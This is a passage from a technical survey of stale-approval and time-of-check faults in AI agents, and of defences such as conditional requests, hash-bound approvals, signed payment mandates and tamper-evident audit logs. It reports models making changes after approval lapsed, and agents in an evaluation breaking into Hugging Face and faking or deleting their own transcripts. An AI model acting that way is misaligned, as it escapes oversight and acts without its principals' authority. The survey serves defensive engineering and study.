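| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

The figures are successful trials. Running the model again added as much as 6.1 seconds, and the balloon moved during that time. At the lower speed, the extra run made the agent miss a click that would have hit. Updating the coordinates or the code took about a thousandth of a second. But these updates have to be written for each task, and they cannot help when the decision itself is out of date, as in another of Chen and Wang's tasks, where a trading signal reversed and the agent needed to choose a different action.

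If a person has approved an action, an automatic update to it is safe only when the update preserves what that person agreed to. Moving a click to follow the same button preserves the agreement, but changing the amount of an approved purchase from $500 to $700 does not.

### Changes between tool calls

Office agents face longer gaps, because they often read something with one tool and act on it with another. For example, an agent might find a free hour in a calendar, but a colleague could take the slot before the agent books a meeting. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this problem before DynWeb. They built TOCTOU-Bench from 66 tasks in an existing benchmark, covering banking, messaging, travel and office software. They examined the correct sequence of tool calls for each task and judged that 56 contained a possible fault, meaning that a later call relied on something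 an earlier call had read and someone else could change. The labels do not measure how often such a change would happen in practice.

They tried three defences with GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- An automatic monitor looked for risky pairs of tools. It detected 25 per cent of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14 per cent in the agent's plans.
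- Fused tools combined a risky pair into one tool, so the model no longer had to interpret the first result before requesting the second call. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

The monitor did poorly because it classified pairs using only the tools' descriptions. The human labellers also considered the user's request, which can determine whether a later step depends on an earlier one.

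With all three defences, the share of executed runs containing a fault fell from 12 to 8 per cent. The 12 per cent is surprisingly low, given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. It may count only the faults the monitor recognised, since 14 per cent of 55 is about eight plans, which is 12 per cent of all 66. If so, the true share of vulnerable runs was much higher before and after the defences were added.

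Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found only two on time-of-check to time-of-use faults, one by Lilienthal and Hong and the other by Jiang and colleagues.

### Why a shorter window is not atomicity

An operation is atomic if nothing can happen between its parts. Lilienthal and Hong call their fused tools atomic, but a fused tool that reads a calendar and then writes to it still makes two requests, 0.07 seconds apart. Another user's booking can arrive between them unless the calendar server prevents it. Jiang and colleagues state that their method has the same limit. In their setup, about 0.13 seconds remained between the last check and the click, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning.

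How much this protects depends on whether an attacker can time the change. Watson's attacks on system-call wrappers worked despite far shorter gaps between check and action, because the attacking program could control when the change happened. Jiang and colleagues argue that a web page cannot do this, since the model's planning time varies and the page cannot observe it.

They estimate the risk with a simple model. If planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b seconds and the remaining window lasts w seconds, a well-timed change lands in it with probability w/(b − a). For planning times of 10 to 15 seconds and a window of 0.13 seconds, that is 0.13/5, or 2.6 per cent. They recorded two hits in 1,000 real trials with the change at a fixed time, and three in another 1,000 with the change at a random time. Real planning times do not follow the model exactly. Even the lower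 measured rate would produce about 20 hits in 10,000 visits, which may be enough for an attacker whose page many agents visit.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested a program that read a database record, checked it and then wrote to it in a separate step. When they forced another change between the check and the write, 45.5 per cent of all writes were unsafe, exactly the same rate as with no check at all. The check missed every case in which the change had made the action unsafe. When other programs made changes at random times instead, the separate check let through at most 0.2 per cent. Checking again therefore protects well against accidental changes but poorly against someone who can control the timing.

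Browsers have no general way to combine a check and a click into one step. Jiang and colleagues suggest two features that would do this. A browser could briefly freeze the part of the page around the target, or it could accept a click together with a description of the expected element and refuse the click if the element no longer matched. Either feature would ensure that the click lands on the intended element, but not that the price on the page still matches the price in the airline's database.

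### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o is an old model, so a more capable one might notice that conditions have changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested five models on 18 tasks that made lasting changes to local services, such as updating a ticket. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions attached to it still held. Partway through, the service withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change when the service did nothing to stop it.

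| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some of the runs.)

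The three strongest models almost always stopped when they received a notice, so they understood the rule. Most did not reliably check for a change themselves. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, which consulted the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs. In some of the runs without a signal, the model could not have discovered the change. In 14 others, its ordinary reading tools would have revealed the change, but GPT still made the unauthorised change in eight and Sonnet in nine.

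Ordinary measures of success can miss the problem. Santos-Grueiro adapted three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark so that the account holder's permission lapsed just before the agent's first change. GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma made the unauthorised change in all three of their runs. The benchmark gave full marks each time because it checked only whether the database ended in the expected state.

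In a second version of the service tasks, the service checked the approval and conditions itself as it made each change. No unauthorised change went through, whichever model was acting.

### Sending the condition with the action

The ticket purchase can work in the same way. Instead of checking the price and then sending an unconditional order, the agent includes the limit in its request:

```json
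{
  "name": "buy_ticket",
  "arguments": {
    "ticket_id": "4471",
    "max_price": "600.00",
    "currency": "USD"
  }
}
```

The airline's server passes the condition to its database as part of the instruction that makes the sale:

```sql
UPDATE tickets SET sold = true
WHERE id = 4471 AND sold = false AND price <= 600.00
```

The database tests the conditions and marks the ticket as sold in one indivisible step. If the price has risen to $700 while the model was planning, no record matches, and the server refuses the order. The server must also charge the price it has just tested, not one it looks up later. A manager who approves this request approves the $600 limit itself, so the same limit appears in the approval, the request and the rule that the server enforces.

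Programmers have long used conditional requests to stop people from overwriting each other's work. In HTTP, the protocol browsers use to talk to web servers, a request can include an "If-Match" header naming the version of a record that the sender last saw. The server refuses the request if the record has changed since. *Atomix* (2026) applies a related idea to agents' tool calls, cancelling and retrying work when something the agent read has gone out of date.

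A version check is stricter than a price limit. It would reject the order if the fare fell from $500 to $480, or if an airline employee corrected a typo in the record. Zheng and colleagues measured the difference on 16 operations in PostgreSQL, a database. In some trials another program's change made the action unsafe, and in others the change was harmless.

| Condition | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
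| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check beforehand | 45.5% | 0% |
| Nothing in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| This record has not changed | 0% | 80% |
| The facts that matter still hold | 0% | 0% |

The condition check in the last row depends on someone having listed all the facts that matter. Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards that their conditions did not cover, such as an expired approval, and the condition check missed all five. The version check caught three, because those hazards also altered the record. It missed the other two, which were changes elsewhere in the database. In one, the agent deleted a file just after another job had begun to depend on it. To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues made both programs lock the file's record before doing anything, so that the deletion could not overlap with the new job.

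A limit on the ticket's fare alone would not cover baggage fees or a change of departure time. A cautious buyer could limit the total cost and require the flight's details to match the ones the agent saw.

The harness, not the model, should supply the version number. Some of the small models that Zheng and colleagues tested often miscopied the number they were shown. Occasionally, another program's change then gave the record that same wrong number, so the check passed when it should have failed. This allowed unsafe writes in 4.9 per cent of decisions overall and 14.7 per cent for Phi-4-mini. When the harness recorded the version as the agent read the record, there were no such unsafe writes.

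When the database blocks an unsafe action, it should also tell the model why. Models that were told only that the version had changed, and then read a possibly outdated copy of the record, tried again in 48.2 per cent of cases. This fell to 1.6 per cent when the refusal included the failed condition and the current value. The database would have blocked the repeated attempts anyway, but they waste time and add misleading entries to the log.

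### When the condition belongs to another system

A single database can enforce a condition only on information it holds. If the manager's approval is stored in a separate service, the ticket server can check that the approval is still valid, but the manager may then withdraw it before the sale goes through. When Zheng and colleagues reproduced this gap, 9.1 per cent of the writes were unsafe. Checking the version of the ticket record would not help, because withdrawing an approval does not change that record.

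Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation for these cases. The approval service issues a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action. The server that performs the action checks the permit and uses it up in the same step, so it doesn't need to contact the approval service at the last moment. However, an unused permit stays valid until it expires, even if the manager changes her mind. A shorter lifetime reduces that risk but makes a slow but legitimate purchase more likely to fail.

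Many shops don't even let buyers send a condition. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), one large AI assistant scaled back its built-in checkout in March 2026 and returned purchases to the merchants' own pages. An ordinary "Buy" button has no field for a maximum price, and the page may omit information the agent needs. In the paper's opening example, an agent must book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget but cannot tell from the rate page whether the final charge will fit.

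New protocols for agent purchases could supply the missing field. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes three: the Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Universal Commerce Protocol, which let agents and sellers exchange checkout information, and the Agent Payments Protocol, which covers authorisation and accountability. *Agentic Commerce World* (2026) matches a buyer's total budget to the checkout steps of the first two and to the signed instructions, called mandates, in the third, which it presents as the closest existing mechanisms. A budget in a mandate protects the buyer only if the seller or payment provider compares it with the final total when charging the buyer.

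A conditional request also helps if the buyer and seller later disagree. *Get In, Decide, Prove* points out that when an agent buys through an ordinary page, only the agent has a record of the terms shown when it decided. If the agent instead sends an order for "at most $600", the seller's records also include the buyer's limit.

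## Faramesh: approval tied to a hash of the action

A price limit suits a purchase that may vary within bounds, but when a manager approves one particular email or payment, a system can tie the approval to a hash of that action so that nobody can use it for a different one. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes such a design with a worked example. Fatmi also developed the software of the same name, so the tests come from its maker.

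Faramesh sits between the agent and its tools. It rewrites each proposed action in a canonical form, then evaluates it against the policy and the current state of the system, including budgets and approvals already given. It returns PERMIT, DENY or DEFER. DEFER suspends the action until something changes, usually because a person has approved it. If the policy is missing or the check times out, the action does not run.

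Write A for the canonical action, P for the policy, S for the state and B for the function that decides. The rule is:

- A may run only if B(A, P, S) = PERMIT.
- B always gives the same answer for the same A, P and S.

The second condition lets an auditor repeat an old decision without running the model again, or find out what the decision would have been under a stricter policy.

### One email, step by step

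The worked example starts with three requests to send an email with the subject "hi" to the same address. The names in the first column are added here for convenience.

| Request | Order of the fields | Body | Extra field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | tool, to, subj, body | "ok" | None |
| Reordered | body, subj, to, tool | "ok" | None |
| Padded | tool, to, subj, body | "ok " with a space at the end | "meta", holding an empty value |

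Faramesh converts all three to the same line, whose hash begins with 6f3c:

```json
{"tool":"email.send","to":"a@x.com","subj":"hi","body":"ok"}
```

The policy engine evaluates the email under version 12 of the policy. Faramesh also hashes the state into a state digest, which identifies the conditions at the time of the decision. The decision is DEFER, so the email waits.

Faramesh adds this decision to a hash chain. The record contains the action's hash, the policy version, the state digest, the decision and the time. Fatmi deliberately keeps executions out of the log, which proves what the engine decided, "not whether downstream systems complied". A firm would need the email server's records to check whether the email went out. Nobody can recover an action from its hash, so repeating the decision requires stored copies of the canonical action, the policy and the state.

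Faramesh also has a "shadow mode" that records decisions without enforcing them. In this mode, an email can go out even though the logged decision is DENY, and the published record format has no field to indicate the mode.

The executor (the program that calls the email server) sends the email only if the request comes with a signed approval for the hash 6f3c. The approval can have an expiry time and a limit of one use, and an operator can revoke it early. The approval is narrower than a grant, which is a permission from an authorization server that may cover many emails.

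The example stops before anyone approves the email. In the design, a manager's click changes the state rather than releasing the email directly, and the policy engine evaluates the email again with the approval among its inputs. If the result is PERMIT, Faramesh signs an approval for the executor. The last step of the example reruns the original decision. With the same policy and state, the result is DEFER again, while a stricter policy or a changed state leads to DENY.

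Fatmi leaves the approval screen to whoever deploys the system. If that screen misdescribes the email, the hash does not protect the manager who approves it. Bybit's signatures likewise covered the exact transaction, but the signers had misunderstood it.

An edit to supplier 118's bank details doesn't change the hash of the joinery firm's payment call, but it does change the state digest if the firm includes the supplier's record in the state. The old approval then no longer matches. The more the state includes, the more often a harmless change will cancel an approval, as with version checks on a database record. A short gap also remains between the executor's check and the payment. Fatmi concedes that closing every such gap would require locking all the shared state.

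### The extra space and the empty field

Under RFC 8785, which defines a canonical form for JSON, the plain and reordered requests would have the same hash. The padded request would have a different hash because its extra space and extra field would be kept.

Faramesh also aims to give the same canonical form to all requests that have the same effect, even if they use different words. Fatmi's examples include "prod" and "production", and two names for one billing service. A rule about deployments to production then applies whether the model writes "prod" or "production", and a manager need not approve an email twice because the model added a space.

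To do this, the canonicalizer needs rules for which differences matter. A space after "ok" hardly matters in an email, but it could change a password or a file name. An empty field is harmless if the email server ignores it, but some interfaces delete the stored value when they receive an empty one. Fatmi does not explain whether Faramesh dropped "meta" because its value was empty or because the field was unexpected. If it was because the field was unexpected, Faramesh would also drop a "meta" field that contained an extra recipient, and the hash would stay the same.

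How much harm that could do depends on what the executor runs, and the paper doesn't settle this. In one passage, the policy engine forwards the canonical action to execution. In another, the engine "does not proxy payloads", which suggests that the request reaches the tool by a separate route. Elsewhere Fatmi requires the hash to match the action presented to the executor, without specifying which version the executor then runs. There are at least three possibilities:

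| What the executor does | Email sent after the padded request | What may differ from the approved action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs the canonical line | "ok" | Nothing in the call |
| Hashes the original request again, then runs the original | "ok " plus the "meta" field | Anything the canonical form leaves out |
| Checks only that some valid approval exists | Whatever the request contains | Everything |

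Running the canonical line is the only one of these options that makes the approved and executed calls identical. It follows the rule from XML signatures that a program should use the data the check covered. But the canonical line must then be a working call. It is in the email example, but Fatmi's formal schema describes an action by its actor, target, operation, resource, parameters, scope of impact and context. In another example in the paper, a "deploy" call and a "release" call with different field names both become the same description of a deployment. A program would have to translate that description into a call that a tool accepts, and the approval would not cover the translation.

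If the executor runs the original request instead, the manager has in effect approved every request that shares the hash. That is safe only if all those requests do the same thing. The executor's canonicalizer must also behave exactly like the policy engine's.

Fatmi is inconsistent about whether the executor must check for an approval bound to the action's hash. In the implementation notes, Fatmi describes this check as an extra defence that correctness does not require, but in the architecture section, Fatmi requires executors to reject any request without such an approval. The executor used in the tests did perform the check.

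Fatmi argues that decisions cannot be deterministic without a canonical form. That is true if "deterministic" means that equivalent requests always get the same answer. But an engine that hashed the exact bytes of each request would give identical requests the same answer, and an auditor could repeat its decisions. It would treat the padded email as a new action that needed its own approval. For payments, a few unnecessary approvals are probably better than a canonicalizer that ignores a field the bank acts on.

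### Two emails that are meant to be the same

Faramesh also uses the hash to prevent duplicates. Once an action has run, its hash counts as "consumed", and the same action cannot run again unless the policy explicitly allows repeats. This stops a retry from sending an email twice.

Suppose, though, that an agent answers "ok" to a colleague's question on Monday and "ok" to a different question on Tuesday. The canonical line contains no date or message number, so both emails have the same hash, and Faramesh would block Tuesday's email by default. A policy that allowed repeats would let it through, but would also allow accidental duplicates. The example line also omits the sender, although the formal schema includes an actor. The schema's context field could hold a number for each occasion, but Fatmi does not require one.

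The paper uses "consumed" for an action that has run in its architecture section, but for a hash that has a final decision in its description of the tests. Under the second meaning, permitting an email would consume its hash, and the rule would block the email before it was ever sent. Fatmi also wants every retry to count as a new attempt with a new decision, but a marker based only on the hash cannot distinguish a retry after a failure from an unwanted duplicate.

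### Tests on one machine

Fatmi tested a prototype on one Apple M1 computer, using 256 policies and 64 kilobytes of state. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95 per cent of decisions took no more than 9.61 milliseconds. Evaluating the policy was the slowest step, with a median of 0.94 milliseconds, compared with 0.71 for writing the record and 0.42 for canonicalization. The total delay would be negligible for an agent that waits several seconds for its model.

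In another test, 10,000 canonicalizations produced one hash, which is the right result for equivalent requests. But this test can't detect when different actions share a hash, because a canonicalizer that gave every action the same hash would also pass. Fatmi partly tested for this error by making 10,000 attempts to use an old approval for a new action, and the executor rejected them all. That rules out a constant hash, but the paper does not report how much the new actions differed from the old ones, and a canonicalizer might wrongly remove small differences.

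Fatmi then sent 1,000,000 copies of one request through 64 workers at the same time, and the request never ran twice. In a related test, 500 requests waited for one approval and all received the same answer, half of them within 2.1 milliseconds of its arrival. The policy engine ran as a single process with one local log, so these results do not extend to several engines on different machines, which would have to agree on which hashes had already been used. They also do not show what happens if an email server sends a message but its reply gets lost.

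The paper reports that every attempt to get around the check failed:

| Attempt | Successes |
| --- | --- |
| Call the tool directly | 0 of 10,000 |
| Reach the tool through different client software | 0 of 10,000 |
| Use an old approval for a new action | 0 of 10,000 |
| Use an approval from an outdated policy version | 0 of 50,000 |
| Run duplicates at the same time | 0 of 1,000,000 |

The coverage figures are hard to reconcile with this. Fatmi defines coverage as:

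coverage = 1 − (executions without a valid approval ÷ all execution attempts)

The measured value was 0.9987 when the tests included bypass attempts and 0.9993 when they did not. Taken literally, these values mean that 13 in every 10,000 attempts led to an unapproved execution with bypass attempts included, and 7 without them. Fatmi attributes the first shortfall from 1 to test probes that tried to execute directly and never received an approval, and the second to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests.

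This explains why those attempts had no approval, but not why they count as executions if the executor blocked them. Fatmi may have counted blocked attempts as executions, in which case no unapproved action ran and only the formula is wrong. Otherwise, some actions did run without approval, and the check could be bypassed, although the paper calls it "non-bypassable".

Even a perfect score would apply only to tools behind an executor that requires approvals. Fatmi says the guarantee fails if an agent can reach a tool another way, and suggests issuing a tool's credentials only after a PERMIT decision. The joinery firm's agent would then have no standing access to the bank's key.

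### Hashing the arguments again before the call

*Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026) proposes a similar check. It is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit such a draft, and this one expires in February 2027. It contains data formats and pseudocode but no test results, and Das notes that pending patent applications cover some of the concepts.

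Das objects that existing approvals often cover a whole session or a class of tools. A user who agrees that an agent may "use tools" has not approved any particular arguments, so consent given for a search can also cover a money transfer. Under the draft, approval of a refund of 12.00 must not authorise one of 1,200.00.

The harness hashes the arguments when the model proposes a call. A protected component then checks the call against the policy and issues a single-use authority, which lasts nine seconds in the draft's example. Any human approval happens before the nine seconds start. The authority is tied to the tool, the destination, the policy version and the one component that may make the call. The protected component also considers where the instruction came from, and should refuse or escalate a payment that originates in a retrieved document rather than a user request.

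The component that invokes the tool hashes the arguments again just before the call and blocks the call if the hash has changed. The pseudocode then passes the original arguments to the tool, not the canonical form. Das answers the question that Fatmi leaves open, but whether that answer is safe depends on the canonical form. The draft permits RFC 8785, under which an approval for the plain email would not cover the padded one. It also permits an "implementation-defined" form, which could ignore the space as Faramesh does.

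Unlike Faramesh, this design treats identical actions as separate. It gives every proposed call a new identifier and a new random number, so Tuesday's "ok" can have its own authority. But if the model proposes Monday's email twice by mistake, the second copy can also get its own authority. A better identifier would come from the task itself, such as an invoice number, which stays the same when an agent repeats itself and changes when the firm owes a new bill.

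Das also requires that no other path can produce the same effect. If an agent is not allowed to use the payment tool, it must also be unable to make the payment with a shell command, a browser or a second agent. Under the draft's definition, a component is the final check only if the effect is technically impossible without going through it. The joinery firm would have to keep the bank's key where only that component could use it, and make sure the agent's browser was never logged in to the bank. The draft does not explain how to do this, so the firm would have to work it out.

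A matching hash gives little protection when the argument is a program, such as a shell script, whose effect depends on files and settings outside the hash. Das classes this as an implementation failure but offers no method for analysing such arguments. ShellPlan addressed that problem for a small part of Bash.

For privacy, Das advises against logging full arguments where a hash is enough. An investigator could then confirm a suspected payment by hashing its details and comparing the result with the logged hash, but could not learn the details of an unknown payment from the log.

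### Signed purchase terms

In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the seller writes out the exact terms of a purchase and the buyer approves a hash of them. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, and released version 0.2 on the same day in April 2026. A FIDO working group will develop it further together with a framework from Mastercard, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. In August, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described version 0.2.

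AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has the merchant first sign a checkout that sets out the purchase. The agent takes the signed checkout to a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code without a language model, where the user approves it. This produces a signed mandate containing a hash of the signed checkout. Before completing the sale, the merchant must verify that the hash matches the checkout it sent. A second mandate gives the payment companies the same hash, so they can link the payment to the purchase without receiving the list of items.

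The hash covers the merchant's exact signed text, so no canonicalization rules are needed for details such as spaces. The merchant also fulfils terms it wrote itself, which removes one translation between approval and execution. The user still depends on the trusted surface to display those terms correctly.

AP2 requires a kind of signature that includes random data. Without the random data, a payment company could hash likely purchases until one matched and learn what the user had bought. The random data should also give two otherwise identical checkouts different hashes, so approval of one would not cover the other.

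If the user will be away, she can sign a set of limits instead, such as an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent later signs the final checkout, and the merchant and payment companies check it against the limits. To stop an agent from using one set of limits for several purchases, the specification forbids it to present the limits again unless the previous attempt was rejected. This rule works only if the agent follows it, and the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. A payment company that saw both attempts could refuse the second, but two unconnected merchants would each see only one.

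## Signed receipts and tamper-evident logs for agent actions

Faramesh's log covers what the policy engine decided, so a firm needs another record to know whether the email went out. The harness usually writes that record, often on the machine where the agent runs. Anyone who takes over the machine can change the record, and the agent may try to change it too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) recounts that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found attempts to fake, edit or delete parts of the agents' transcripts. The investigators also reported a limited number of successful demonstrations of faked tool calls.

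Schneier and Kelsey (1999) worked on a simpler version of this problem in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*. Their method, also described in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, protects the entries that a machine wrote before someone broke into it. The machine attaches to each entry j a code computed with a secret key Aⱼ, then replaces the key with its hash, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and destroys the old one. An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only the current key and cannot work out the earlier ones, so any change to the first 500 entries can be detected. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the starting key and can recompute all the others to check the log.

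Schneier and Kelsey point out that no method can protect entries written after the break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. The intruder can also delete old entries, and nobody will notice until the trusted machine next inspects the log. If the two machines had a fast, reliable connection, the logging machine could send each entry to the trusted machine as it wrote it.

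### Merkle trees

Schneier and Kelsey assumed that the log's keeper was honest until the break-in, but *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the keeper might cheat from the start and that outside auditors will check its work. Auditing a hash chain is slow because the auditor has to go through every entry between two points. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving one event is present might take 800 megabytes of data. Their prototype, which arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, needed only 3 kilobytes.

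To build a Merkle tree, a program hashes each entry, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until a single hash, the root, remains. Here is a tree for four payments by the joinery firm's agent, with invented hashes:

```
               91be (root)
              /           \
          3d07             c4a2
         /    \           /    \
      5a11    e27f     08c3    b6d4
       |       |        |       |
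    payment payment  payment payment
       1       2        3       4
```

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose an auditor has the details of payment 2 and the root, 91be. The log's operator supplies two more hashes, 5a11 and c4a2, and the auditor does the rest:

1. Hash payment 2, which gives e27f.
2. Hash 5a11 together with e27f, which gives 3d07.
3. Hash 3d07 together with c4a2, which gives 91be.

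If someone had altered payment 2, the last step would give a different root. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three payments. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of 80 million entries needs at most 27 hashes.

A consistency proof shows that new entries were added to the end of a log without changing the earlier ones. When the log held three payments, its root was the hash of 3d07, which covers payments 1 and 2, and 08c3, which covers payment 3. Suppose that root was 77f0 and the auditor kept a copy. After payment 4, the operator supplies 3d07, 08c3 and b6d4, which covers payment 4. The auditor hashes 3d07 with 08c3 and gets the old root, 77f0. The auditor then hashes 08c3 with b6d4 to get c4a2, and hashes 3d07 with c4a2 to get the new root. Both roots depend on the same 3d07 and 08c3, so the first three payments have not changed and payment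 4 comes after them.

### Why an outsider must hold a checkpoint

A checkpoint records the root, the number of entries and the time, and the log's operator usually signs it. The auditor in the example could detect a change only because she had kept the old root. Otherwise, as with a hash chain, an operator could recompute everything undetected. *Verifiable data structures*, transparency.dev's guide to this kind of log, therefore recommends that clients keep their own copies of past roots.

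*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes the same precaution for a small program that writes an agent's actions to a hash-chained file. An outside witness stores the number of records and the latest hash at regular intervals. It can then detect if any record that existed at its last check has been deleted.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured the effect of outside checkpoints in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Their recorder groups events into batches of 100, builds a Merkle tree for each batch, and publishes to a blockchain a root that also covers all earlier batches. They tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and counted how often the verifier detected the tampering.

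| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle batches | With published roots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit or delete an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap two events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Write a second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain did not detect changes to the last event, because no later entry held its hash. The Merkle batches caught those changes because the verifier had the hashes from when the recorder closed the batch. An intruder who controls the machine before it publishes a root can still alter events not yet covered by a published root and recompute their hashes. With batches of 100 events and one event a second, up to 100 seconds of the log is exposed.

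The last row of the table describes a danger for any log with several readers. A dishonest operator can keep two versions of the log and show each reader a different one. Both versions will pass every check a reader can run alone, so readers can discover this only by comparing checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach therefore require everyone who adds an event to pass the resulting checkpoint to auditors immediately, and they assume that at least one auditor is honest. Some newer logs use witness cosigning, in which independent parties also sign each checkpoint.

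### Certificate Transparency

The best-known working example of such logs is Certificate Transparency (Laurie et al., 2013), which protects websites. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate signed by a company called a certification authority. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can issue a certificate for a bank's website to a criminal. Certificate Transparency places certificates in public Merkle-tree logs, so the bank can look for any it did not request.

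When a log accepts a certificate, its operator returns a signed timestamp. In the later specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the signature covers the certificate's contents and a hash of the issuer's key, so a timestamp for one certificate is not valid for another. The browser checks the timestamp against the certificate it is about to rely on. Ordinary agent logs lack this link between what was logged and what is used.

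Authorities usually put the timestamps inside the certificate. Each timestamp's signature has to cover the certificate before the timestamp is added, so the authority first submits a "precertificate", which has the same contents except for the field that holds the timestamps. To check the signature, the browser reconstructs the contents without that field, much as a SAML verifier removes the signature before hashing the rest.

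Chrome rejects any publicly trusted certificate without enough timestamps. A certificate valid for up to 180 days needs timestamps from two logs, and a longer-lived one needs three. In both cases, at least two organisations must run the logs. A copy of Chrome stops enforcing this rule if it hasn't received a new list of approved logs for 70 days. Most of the approved logs have followed the 2013 specification, but Chrome has also accepted a newer design since version 134.

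A timestamp is a promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed time, so it does not prove that the operator has added it. Anyone who holds the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and an operator who cannot supply one has broken the promise. Laurie and colleagues also stress that the logs do not prevent bad certificates, so somebody has to watch the logs and act. They advise treating each log as a trusted third party because its operator could show different versions to different people.

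Under an equivalent rule for agents, the payments server would refuse any call that arrived without a log's signed timestamp for that exact call. The logged request would then have to match the one the server received. But the timestamp would not show whether the bank had moved the money, because a payment happens after the request, whereas a browser uses the logged certificate itself.

### Three places to write an agent's log

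Three designs from 2026 apply these methods to agents. Agent Flight Recorder runs on the agent's own machine. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway on a separate machine that allows or denies each tool call. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which the service that receives the call writes the log entry.

| Design | Who writes the entry | When | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
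| Agent Flight Recorder | A recorder on the agent's machine | After the tool returns its result | Request, decision and effect |
| aiAuthZ | A gateway on another machine | Before the call runs | Request and decision |
| Sello | The service that received the call | After it performs or refuses the call | Hashes of the request and the reply, and the outcome |

Agent Flight Recorder has the most complete log entries. Each entry records the proposed action, the policy decision, the command as sent to the tool and the result. If a person approved the action, the entry also includes the wording of the approval prompt, which would help an investigator determine whether the prompt misled the approver. Other fields identify the documents the agent read, the versions of its code and any other agent that delegated the task.

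Structured fields also make a log easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one policy check in a simulated attack, a text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search by field returned only the right event. They acknowledge that they chose the queries themselves and that plain text logging is a weak baseline.

However, one program on one machine writes the whole entry. If a bug or an intruder gives it the wrong command, its records of the request and the execution can match and both be false, as in Watson's attacks on system-call wrappers.

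The aiAuthZ gateway stores its policy and log where the agent has no credentials to access them. It also links each decision to a person by requiring a tool call to cite an identified user's latest signed message. By default, the gateway returns "allow" or "deny" and the harness makes any permitted call, so the log doesn't show whether the call took place or whether its arguments stayed the same. An optional mode reduces this uncertainty by having the gateway forward permitted calls itself.

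The gateway and the user share a secret key for those messages, so checking is fast but the gateway could forge a user's message. Kodathala acknowledges that the log can therefore convince the firm that runs the gateway, but not an outsider who distrusts that firm.

### A receipt from the receiving service

Sello is meant for agent owners who do not trust the company that runs their agent. Figuera assumes an adversary who controls the agent, its machine, its network connection and all of the operator's logs. The adversary can also read the public log and submit junk to it, but does not have the owner's private key or any honest service's signing key. At least one of the services the agent calls must be honest.

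Suppose the joinery firm rents its agent from a hosting company, and a separate payments company runs the payments server. A payment would then go through these steps:

1. The firm gives the agent an access token that contains the firm's public encryption key. The token's issuer signs it, so neither the agent nor the hosting company can substitute another key.
2. The agent presents the token to the payments server, which checks the issuer's signature and makes or refuses the payment.
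3. The server prepares a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and the reply, the time, and the outcome: success, error or denied.
4. The server encrypts the receipt with the firm's key, signs it with its own key and submits it to a public Merkle-tree log with independent witnesses.
5. The firm searches the log for the hash of its token, checks the signature and the inclusion proof, and decrypts the receipt.

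The payments company is a second writer, a party outside the harness with its own record of the event. The hosting company cannot forge the payments company's receipts or alter them afterwards. A receipt contains only hashes of the request and the reply, so the firm needs its own copies of both to interpret it. If the manager's approval covers a hash of the call in the same canonical form, the firm can compare that hash with the request hash in the receipt. A difference would show that the payments server received a call the manager had not approved.

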